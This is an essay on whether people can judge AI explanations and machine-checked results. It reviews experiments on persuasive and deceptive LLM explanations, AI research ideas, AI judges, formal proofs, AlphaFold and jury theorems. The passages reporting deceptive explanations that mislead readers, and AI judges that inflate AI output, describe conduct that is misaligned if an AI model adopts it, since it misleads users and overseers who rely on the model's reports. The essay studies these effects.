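Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures for full reasoning are a little more encouraging, because it led people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

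In every group, a reader's approval was weak evidence that an answer was right. If an answer has a 50 per cent chance of being right, and someone accepts it after reading arguments for and against, that chance rises only to about 59 per cent.

Wrong explanations did more damage in an earlier experiment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge claims about facts in Wikipedia that were written to fool a checker. People who saw only the claim were right 59 per cent of the time. An explanation from ChatGPT raised this to 74 per cent, and ten passages from Wikipedia raised it to 73 per cent. People took about a minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

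People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims correctly 87 per cent of the time when its verdict was right, but only 35 per cent of the time when it was wrong. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who had no help were right 49 per cent of the time, and people who read the passages were right 54 per cent of the time. Some readers said they had believed ChatGPT's explanation because it quoted its sources, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

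*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more a verdict changes people's beliefs when it comes with an explanation. 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from the AI model GPT-3, and could then change their ratings. Wrongly labelling a false headline "true" raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. Wrongly labelling a true headline "false" lowered belief in it by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

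Deceptive explanations also moved ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, and it doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments, because an honest explanation has less room to move the rating of someone who already leans towards the truth.

Readers noticed some bad logic. An explanation is *logically valid* when its reasons, if true, would establish its conclusion. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations of false headlines were 0.35 points less persuasive when they were invalid, though they found no clear difference for true headlines. A reader can check validity from the text, but usually needs outside knowledge to check whether the reasons are true. Yet people who considered themselves well informed about a false headline's topic were slightly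 easier to persuade that it was true.

### Illusions of understanding

People also misjudge how well they have understood an explanation. As *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they know how bicycles and zips work, but lose confidence when asked to explain the mechanism in detail. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Chromik and colleagues later found, similarly, that people who had read an AI system's explanations felt that they understood the system but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

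In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI tools could cause such *illusions of understanding* across whole fields of science. Researchers might think they understand a result because an AI predicts it well. They might believe they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tools. They might also treat a tool as neutral when it reflects a point of view that comes from its data and its makers. Messeri and Crockett based their warning on earlier research on how people think, and had not measured how often scientists fall for these illusions.

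Palod and colleagues provide a small example of the first kind. They asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes 56.5 per cent of the time for the AI's actual reasoning and 83 per cent of the time for the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written those arguments afterwards to defend an answer it had been given. When participants found the actual reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly, compared with 67 per cent judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

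A feeling of understanding can also increase trust. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people who read AI-written text alongside charts of an AI's decisions rated their understanding and trust higher, and the analysis suggests that the feeling of understanding accounted for part of the increase in trust. These ratings don't show whether anyone understood the decisions better. Incorrect explanations can also affect people after they stop using them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on recognising architectural styles in which people who had worked with incorrect explanations did worse when they later worked alone.

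Asking people for details or for a prediction exposes the illusion. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that answers that dolphins swim, with the explanation that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect the model to answer that starfish swim. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

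Making readers think for themselves can also help. In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, people who saw an AI's reasons phrased as questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than people who read explanations from an AI that was always right. In other experiments, people relied less on wrong advice when they had to form a view before seeing it, but they found this more tiring.

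### Fok and Weld on verification

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Fok and Weld count a decision as improved only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This excludes cases where an explanation simply persuades people to copy a more accurate AI.

Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way out, a person has to trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. The route is a certificate, and the person can use it even if the AI is usually wrong. Like other certificates, it can prove the AI's answer right but not wrong, because a faulty route doesn't show that there is no way out.

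Now suppose the maze has three exits and the AI says which is nearest. A route to that exit is no longer enough to verify the answer. Fok and Weld think that showing the shortest route to each exit would be enough, because people could compare the routes. But people would still be relying on the AI to have found the shortest routes, and they would have to search the maze again to rule out a shorter one.

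Many explanations describe how an AI reached its answer without helping anyone verify it. Suppose an AI decides that a film review is positive and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, which praise the special effects and the theme. Those phrases make the answer look right, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, and the reader may wrongly reject the answer too. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore think it matters more whether an explanation helps people verify the answer than whether it faithfully describes how the AI reached it.

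They support the argument with 29 tasks from published experiments. In 24 of them, they judge that the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people and AI together did no better than the stronger of the two. In the other three, the combination did better, but it also did so when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence. In the remaining five tasks, four on answering questions and one on solving mazes, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and the combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone every time.

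The match is perfect, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks when the results were already public, and the sorting takes judgement. Two of the experiments used multiple-choice questions about long texts, and they put one in each group. Sorting new tasks before running the experiments would give stronger evidence. The argument does explain the results on Wikipedia claims, where people who could read the sources were less easily misled than people who read only ChatGPT's account of them.

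### Research ideas before and after the experiment

Experts know more than the participants in most of these experiments, but they too must judge many ideas before anyone has tested them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 79 researchers in language processing to score proposals without knowing which came from other researchers and which from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI model had rewritten all the proposals in the same style, so fluency should have made little difference to the scores.

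The reviewers rated the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The researchers may not have offered their best work, since on average they ranked these ideas only in the top 43 per cent of all their past ideas. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting and novel they found an idea, but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was. The reviewers also often disagreed about which ideas were among the best and worst. When Si and colleagues compared one half of the reviewers with the other, the two halves agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

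In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), the same team had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas, assigned at random. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiment but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

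| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI's ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lower at the end, on every measure. The final gap could be due to chance, since there were only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

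Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work. One admitted, "This is pretty hard to predict." After seeing the results, reviewers recognized that some methods barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. One AI proposal had planned to use a dataset that doesn't exist. Others had impressed reviewers with plans for studies involving native speakers or other experts, but the researchers replaced those studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out the six ideas with such changes did not change the conclusions.

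The size of the fall may not apply to newer systems or other fields, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind the models of late 2026 and all the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. The more general problem is that the first scores predicted the second poorly. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the results provide no evidence that reviewers could pick the ideas that would succeed.

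### Thousands of scientists and a few AI judges

AI systems now produce too many ideas for people to spend 100 hours on each. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that wrote 100 papers in under ten days. Developers often use AI models to judge such output. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares these AI judges with experts.

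Researchers extracted the research question from each of more than 120,000 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 AI models propose hypotheses to answer it, and invited the preprint's authors to rate five of these hypotheses. They received about 25,000 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI and did not rate any human hypotheses for comparison.

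The scientists rated a hypothesis as more probable, but less novel, the more closely it resembled their own. When deciding whether they would pursue an idea, they gave more weight to how probable it seemed than to how novel it seemed. Ideas unlike anything in the field therefore start at a disadvantage, whether or not they are right. Favouring familiar hypotheses may still be sound judgement, since a scientist's own hypothesis often has evidence behind it. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses, even though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

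The AI judges' scores had a correlation of at most 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. Scientists gave weak ideas low marks, while the AI judges scored nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale, even when Bao and colleagues encouraged them to use the extremes. The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and the authors' 4.36, while DeepSeek R1 gave them 7.30 and 6.20.

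Bao and colleagues then trained a model on the scientists' ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, it identified 69 per cent of the time which one a scientist considered more novel. Pairs of human reviewers at academic conferences agreed 61 per cent of the time on which of two papers was better. By that standard, the model predicts scientists' opinions reasonably well. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so neither the ratings nor the model's accuracy in predicting them shows which hypotheses are true.

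### Reading a new explanation

Most of the experiments on persuasion used questions with known answers, readers without specialist training and models that are now old, so their exact percentages won't carry over to new explanations. The basic difficulty should still apply, because Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who couldn't work out the answers, and nobody can look up the answer to a new question either.

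The share of new explanations that are right may also be much lower than the half that Palod and colleagues arranged. Suppose only one in ten is right, and a reader is as accurate as the people who saw arguments for and against. If that reader accepts an explanation, the chance that it is right rises from 10 to about 14 per cent. Experts reading in their own field should do better, but the results on research ideas show that expertise is not always enough.

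Expertise helps most when the text contains what the reader needs to verify the claim. The mathematicians who read OpenAI's refutation of the unit distance conjecture knew the tools it used and could check each step on the page. Biologists cannot confirm a proposed mechanism from the text alone, because the evidence they need is in a cell.

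## Whether a check requires understanding

A person can check a proof without following it. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading every Lean proof in OpenAI's October release and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. In the most extreme case so far, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, yet Buzzard told a reporter soon afterwards, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

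Some people think a check without understanding is enough, because a source with a good record deserves belief even if no one understands its reasons. Others think that mathematics and science have to give people reasons they can share.

### Believing a reliable source

Most of what people know comes from sources they could not check. They rely on thermometers, calculators and doctors without knowing how these produce their answers. In philosophy, *reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer does not understand that process.

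Scientists relied on calculations they could not fully follow long before language models. Physicists use Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by running a large number of random trials. Crooked Timber (2026) recounts that physicists used some of these simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. The philosopher Paul Humphreys coined the term *epistemic opacity* for processes that are too fast and complicated for anyone to follow in full.

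Reliabilists can also point out that understanding is less dependable than it feels. Mathematicians who followed Kempe's proof thought they knew why four colours were enough to colour any map, but the proof was wrong. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true should prefer a sound certificate that nobody can follow to a persuasive argument that experts have read.

A good track record is a reason to trust a new answer only if the new case resembles the old ones. The proof checker Lean applies the same rules to every proof, so its record on short proofs carries over to long ones, barring software bugs. An AI that proposes theories has no such fixed procedure, so its record carries over less well to new theories.

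### Reasons that people can share

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, base their objection on the idea that a proof lets people believe a claim without taking anyone's word for it. They accept that mathematicians constantly trust each other outside their own specialities, and that published proofs are full of gaps, unstated assumptions and small mistakes. But a trained reader can in principle check a published proof alone, which requires being able to follow it. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight, and that Alpöge's code meets neither requirement.

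A trained reader could in principle check Alpöge's code, since every step is explicit. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, reading all 17 million lines would take about 24 years, and the reader might still not be able to say what the main idea was. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, but the missing thing is insight. The grounds for believing the theorem are as strong as mathematicians have for almost any result.

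A week before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman raised a related worry about OpenAI's October papers in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes the claims Lean has checked, but calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks he knows a result is true only once he has studied it and convinced himself.

Friedman takes his standard from Descartes, who accepted nothing that he could still doubt. The standard is too strict for most of life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians are unusual in being able to meet it. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis. Someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a line that meets it in three, and will see why the claim is true when the attempt fails. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh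 Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who concedes only when forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's part. But a human sceptic who concedes has learned something from the dialogue, whereas people who read Lean's output learn only that it found no errors.

"Appeal to authority" covers very different cases. Someone who reads the joint statement about the Riemann proof relies on other people's word, while someone who runs a checker on their own machine relies on a program whose code they can inspect, which is more like using a telescope than consulting an expert. Friedman's standard rules out both, along with most of the theorems mathematicians cite in their own papers.

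### Tymoczko and the four-colour theorem

This dispute is older than AI mathematics. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether Appel and Haken had really proved the four-colour theorem. He thought a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read it from beginning to end and see that it works. Appel and Haken's argument was only partly surveyable. They showed on paper that the theorem holds if each arrangement of regions on a long list has a certain property. A computer confirmed the property for every arrangement, but nobody had read through the computer's work.

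The case for the theorem therefore included a report that a particular machine running a particular program had given a certain output. Tymoczko regarded this as an experimental result. Philosophers had usually held that people know theorems by reasoning alone, so he concluded that anyone who accepted this one had changed what "theorem" and "proof" mean.

Tymoczko illustrated the argument with a story about Simon, a brilliant mathematician on Mars who at first publishes proofs that his colleagues can follow. Later, Simon announces results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow, and the other Martians start writing "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" was the same kind of step. He granted that people have better evidence for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, but that evidence is about machines and is not mathematics.

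Two replies appeared the following year. The philosopher Paul Teller argued that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so finding another way to check doesn't change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematics had always contained an element of experiment. Someone who does a long multiplication on paper relies on their eyesight and memory, and assumes they followed the rules each time.

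These replies are a convincing defence of Appel and Haken's proof. They also show that the argument was really about understanding why the theorem holds. A person who surveys a proof usually learns this, but may not learn it from Teller's other ways of checking. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the whole theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. This removed most of the remaining doubt about the computer's part, but people still had no short explanation of why four colours suffice.

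### Proof as a social process

Also in 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea that machines could prove programs correct. They argued that people come to believe a theorem because others read its proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's October papers. They say a machine-checked proof that nobody can read carries one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".

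Their best example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole sealed inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Euler could not exclude these shapes because the concepts he needed did not exist in 1750. Mathematicians argued for about another century before they settled which solids the formula covers, and they improved the claim by reading and attacking the proof.

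A proof assistant might have shortened that century-long process, since its users would have had to define "solid" at the start, but it would not have shown them which definition was worth having.

DeMillo and Lipton also predicted that formal provers would always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but this prediction was soon outdated. Their preprint is dated 18 November 2026, and Alpöge released his proof two days later.

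*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (August 2026) argues that the 1979 paper was right to say that unread proofs do not produce belief, but wrong to say that mechanical checking was futile. In the release of ten formal results it examines, the part that still needed an expert reader made up 0.263 per cent of the material, and nobody had read even that. The Riemann proof counts against the idea that an unread proof cannot persuade anyone, because mathematicians believed it almost at once. But they believed it only after many people had checked the code, so the social process that DeMillo and Lipton describe still took place, applied to the checks instead of the argument.

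### AlphaFold and scientific knowledge

In the natural sciences, the same disagreement has centred on AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Researchers had determined about 170,000 structures by 2020, mostly by experiment, and AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million by 2024. Most scientists who use a predicted structure never test it, and nobody knows a general principle of protein folding that they could derive the structure from.

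Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, sets out three claims that each seem reasonable but cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Scientific knowledge cannot be *strongly opaque*, meaning that no human has it and no human has any way to get at it.

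If AlphaFold's predictions follow from a principle of protein folding, that principle is in the model's parameters, where nobody can read it. Anyone who counts the predictions as knowledge, and thinks knowledge must rest on a known principle, then has to accept that scientific knowledge includes a principle that no scientist knows.

The argument for counting the predictions as knowledge is that scientists treat them as knowledge. Drug researchers take a predicted structure from the database and design molecules to fit it, just as they would with a measured structure. They would use it the same way if it were called "quasi-knowledge".

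The argument for requiring a principle is that a good track record alone does not seem to be enough. People know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the theory that predicts it. But someone who knows that one lottery ticket in a million wins does not know that their own ticket will lose. Zakharova also imagines a guru who reliably predicts which future discoveries will win Nobel Prizes, though few people would call those predictions science.

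If a black box fell from the sky, it would be absurd to add its contents to scientific knowledge before anyone could open it.

Zakharova gives up the claim about opacity. The philosopher Alexander Bird holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science as an institution rather than to any scientist's mind. On his account, a result qualifies if someone could state it as a proposition, science has ways to filter out false results of that kind, and other scientific work can use it. Zakharova thinks AlphaFold meets these conditions. Unlike the black box, it learned from existing data, and researchers publish tests of its accuracy and correct its errors.

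The weakest step is the assumption that AlphaFold contains a principle of folding. Zakharova sets aside the possibility that it relies on shortcuts unrelated or barely related to how proteins fold, but Oh and Jin's example of the X-ray markers shows why that possibility matters. A less demanding answer would relax the requirement for a principle and count a prediction as knowledge if it comes from enough data by well-tested methods. Zakharova objects that this shows only that AlphaFold is reliable, but reliability may be all anyone needs for one protein's shape. The lottery comparison does not fit very well either, because every ticket has the same odds, while AlphaFold bases each prediction on that protein's own sequence and attaches a confidence score.

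AlphaFold's reliability also varies with the question. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an analysis of 74 structures of one family of cell receptors. AlphaFold 3 got the overall shape right, but it often misplaced the small molecules that bind to the receptor, and their position is what a drug designer most wants to know.

### Whether anybody can vouch for an opaque model

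Scientists also depend on colleagues whose work they could not check. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks this requires trust, which differs from mere reliance. A climber is disappointed if the rope she relies on breaks, but a scientist whose colleague invents data is betrayed, because she trusted the colleague to follow accepted procedures and report honestly. Only someone who can take responsibility can be trusted in this sense.

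Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, reconstructs the usual rule that scientists may rely on an instrument they do not understand, as long as somebody trustworthy understands how it works and takes responsibility for it. Somebody meets these conditions for an ordinary microscope, but nobody does for a large neural network, because even its developers do not know everything it learned in training. The chain of trust therefore ends at the network, which cannot be held accountable.

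Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that this poses no new problem and offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. Scientists can use the model without understanding it, but researchers must establish by experiment that it is reliable for a given purpose, and other scientists must be able to trust the people who ran those tests. Other philosophers add that empirical science always involves some risk of error, even without AI, so full transparency is too much to ask of a machine.

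Ortmann's reply works for AlphaFold because biologists could test it well. Every two years since 1994, research teams have competed to predict protein structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet released. The organisers already have the answers, as Penadés did, and they have many of them. There is no comparable test for an AI that proposes, say, a new theory of ageing. The people who vouch for it could honestly report how it did on other questions, but Koskinen's worry about the new theory would remain. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already argued that the principles that entitle scientists to rely on such models are philosophically new.

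### Opaque people and opaque machines

People cannot fully explain their own reasoning either. The chemist August Kekulé said that the structure of benzene came to him in a dream, and nobody rejected the structure for that reason. So it may seem unfair to reject an AI's explanation because the AI's reasoning is opaque.

Mo gives three reasons for treating people differently from AI models. A scientist who gives unreliable explanations loses their reputation, and one who cheats can lose their career. Colleagues can also ask a scientist follow-up questions, whereas a model's answers may not reflect how it reached its result. Mo proposes that AI agents should automatically record what they do, so that the records can replace these social controls.

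These reasons explain why people believe a colleague's report of an experiment, but they are much weaker reasons to believe an explanation. Reputation and sanctions discourage dishonesty and carelessness, but Kempe was honest and well known. Psychologists have also found that people often give sincere but false accounts of why they reached a decision. Companies that release AI results do have reputations to lose, even if their models don't.

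The work of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a better test of how people treat opaque reasoning. In 1913 he sent G. H. Hardy in Cambridge a letter with about 120 results and almost no proofs. Ramanujan credited some of his formulas to a goddess. Hardy thought several results in the letter had to be true, because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them, but some of the claims about prime numbers were wrong. Mathematicians accepted that Ramanujan could discover results by any method, but they still required proofs, and they spent decades proving what they could from his notebooks.

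Philosophers of science distinguish between how someone arrives at an idea and how others justify it. In Mo's example, a neural network found patterns in knots, and mathematicians proved the theorems that the patterns suggested. The network's opacity made no difference to the result. On this view, people have never accepted opaque reasoning as a justification when they could get a better one. There is a double standard between humans and machines only where no independent justification is available, as when a patient accepts an experienced doctor's hunch. The hunch deserves belief to the extent that the doctor has been right in similar cases, and the same should apply to a machine.

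### Whether some explanations are beyond people

An AI's result may be true and still rest on concepts that people do not have. Carter calls this the *legibility problem*. If people could learn those concepts with enough effort, the problem would be temporary.

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that humans can never grasp some explanations. In 1989 he introduced the term *cognitive closure* for cases in which a type of mind cannot form the concepts that a theory requires. Monkeys, for example, cannot grasp what an electron is. McGinn argued that humans likewise cannot form the concepts needed to explain how the brain produces consciousness. People learn about consciousness by introspection and about the brain by observation, but neither method shows them both. He thought that any concept they could build from either source would fail to connect the two. On this view, there is a true and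 perfectly natural explanation that no human will ever have.

Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. A computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can run. Deutsch thinks people are universal in a similar way, so another mind could outdo them only in speed and memory, and technology can supply more of both. He considers the belief that humans cannot explain some part of nature no better than belief in the supernatural.

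McGinn underrates how far people can reason beyond what they perceive. Physicists work with curved space-time, which is unlike anything they have experienced. Unlike monkeys, which cannot ask about electrons, people can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness.

Deutsch's argument does not show that a person who can run a program can also understand it. A patient person could carry out every step of Lean's checks on the Riemann proof by hand and still have no idea why the theorem is true. Deutsch could reply that understanding is also something a brain computes, so a person with enough help could run that computation too. Even if he is right, this only tells us what people could do with unlimited time and aids, not whether a mathematician will understand a particular proof during their career.

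### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game only by playing against itself, so it did not get its concepts from human players. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues reported trying to extract some of these concepts and teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for positions in which it rated one line of play clearly above another, and calculated a simple pattern in the numbers that separated the two lines. They treated each pattern as a possible concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same type.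 They also required each concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games.

The grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each stage had only a dozen or so positions, so the smallest of these gains amounts to one extra correct answer. The study also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or easier positions. Still, the study is direct evidence that strong players can pick up ideas from a machine that learned without human teaching.

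The grandmasters saw moves and lines of play but no description of the concept in words. They may have learned to use an idea that they could not explain, which is only part of understanding it. The selection also favoured ideas that are easy to teach, because Schut and colleagues discarded any concept that the weaker AlphaZero could not learn. Their results do not show whether people could have learned the discarded concepts.

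### Turning the Riemann code into readable mathematics

Mathematicians began looking for the ideas in Alpöge's code on the day he released it. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components, links them to 107 definitions and theorems in the code, and summarises the proof in three steps.

The hard step is an estimate showing that certain sums over prime numbers never rise much above √*x* when *x* is between *Y* and *Y*<sup>3/2</sup>. If *Y* is 10,000, for example, the range ends at a million. Such ranges exist for arbitrarily large *Y*.

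The argument then rules out zeros of the zeta function with real part greater than ½, because such a zero would affect the sums in a way that conflicts with the estimate. The zeros that the hypothesis concerns are placed symmetrically about ½, so if there are none on the right, there are none on the left, and all of them have real part exactly ½.

This outline is already a kind of explanation. Two kernels accepted, on its own, the argument that the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, so a reader can be sure that the outline's main division is logically sound. Readers of most summaries of long proofs can't be sure of that. But nearly all of the difficulty is in proving the estimate, which depends on several advanced parts of number theory. A one-sentence description doesn't explain why they combine to produce it.

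Another guide, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, is an interactive map of every file in the code, coloured by area of mathematics. A program assigns the areas from the names in the code, and they match a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. The map can help someone decide where to look, but nothing certifies that its labels are correct.

### What is lost without understanding

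People can use a certified claim even if nobody knows why it is true. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for a family of functions that Alpöge's proof covers. Programmers can now rely on that test without reading Alpöge's code. DeMillo and Lipton overlook cases like this when they put the usefulness of an unreadable proof at effectively zero. They argue that a result such as "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …" was valid all along, but that only a proof of the hypothesis lets anyone drop the "if".

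Without understanding, people mainly lose the ability to do something new with the argument. In Fortune (2026), Buzzard describes understanding as making something "fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate the result from the idea. A mathematician who has done this can try the idea on another problem, or see which assumption the theorem doesn't need. A certificate covers one statement, so someone with only the certificate who needs a slightly different statement has to ask the AI for another proof.

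They also lose a safeguard against mistakes. Buzzard gives the example of someone who says that 131 times 137 is four million. He can reject this without a calculator because he knows that the product of two odd numbers is odd. Someone who knew only that calculators are reliable would have to redo the calculation. This can matter a great deal in medicine, where doctors who prescribe metformin without knowing its full mechanism have less information to guide them when a patient differs from the people in the trials.

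How serious these losses are depends on what proofs are for. *Epistemic Value of Proof* criticises the view that their ultimate goal is correctness, and points out that this view makes automated systems the ideal provers. The mathematician William Thurston held instead that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", and that theorems are valuable as a way to get there. Bessis (2026) uses Thurston's sentence as an epigraph to *The fall of the theorem economy*, then describes how he once announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a younger mathematician would write out the proof. Nobody did, and he thinks this was because he had removed the incentive by claiming the result.

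AI could repeat this on a large scale if mathematicians continue to give most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. Tao wants them to give more credit for exposition and for finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematicians have sometimes rewarded a new proof of a known theorem. In 1896, mathematicians used complex analysis to prove roughly how many primes there are below any large number. About half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that didn't need it, and Selberg won a Fields Medal in 1950 partly for that work.

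## Whether collective judgement can settle a disputed answer

A committee can settle who wins a medal because the winner is whoever it chooses, but its decision cannot make a proof correct. For eleven years, mathematicians wrongly agreed that Kempe had proved the four-colour theorem. A dispute may end because somebody finds a decisive argument, but it may also end because one side loses a vote or gives up, so agreement is evidence for an answer only if people would have been less likely to agree on it had it been wrong.

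### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority vote is good evidence. If three voters are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent. The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. A majority of 101 such voters is right about 98 per cent of the time, and the figure approaches 100 per cent as voters are added.

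If each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority is right about 16 per cent of the time with 101 voters, and less than 0.1 per cent of the time with 1,001.

The theorem assumes that there are two possible answers, that people vote for the one they believe, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that their errors are independent. Later versions allow more than two answers, as long as each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. But the right answer still has to be among the options, and with a new explanation it may not be.

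Shared errors obviously threaten independence, but the philosopher Franz Dietrich made a deeper objection in 2008. He argued that nobody can justify independence and competence together. If we take one particular question and hold fixed everything that might influence all the voters, such as the published evidence, their remaining errors may well be independent. But nobody can know that each voter is more likely than not to be right on that question, because the evidence may be misleading. If we instead draw a question at random from a large collection, the voters' past record can show that they are usually right on such questions. Their errors are then no longer independent, because a misleading question misleads many of them at once.

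Suppose four questions in five are straightforward, and each voter gets those right 70 per cent of the time. The rest are misleading, and each voter gets those right 20 per cent of the time. Each voter is then right 60 per cent of the time on average, the figure that seemed to make a majority of 101 voters 98 per cent reliable. But the majority is almost always right on the straightforward questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right about 80 per cent of the time, and adding voters can't raise this.

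Competence is the harder premise to defend on a new question, because nobody can tell in advance whether the question is misleading. If mathematicians had voted on Erdős's unit distance conjecture in April 2026, a month before an AI refuted it, most would have chosen the wrong answer, and polling more of them would only have made that answer look more certain.

### When one person can convince a group

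Mathematicians didn't vote on the refutation. They read it and changed their minds, which a model of independent votes leaves out. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when a group adopts the right answer even though most of its members start with a wrong one. In 1986 he and Alan Ellis set out four conditions:

- The members share a system of ideas, such as arithmetic, for judging answers.
- They have enough information to reach the answer within that system.
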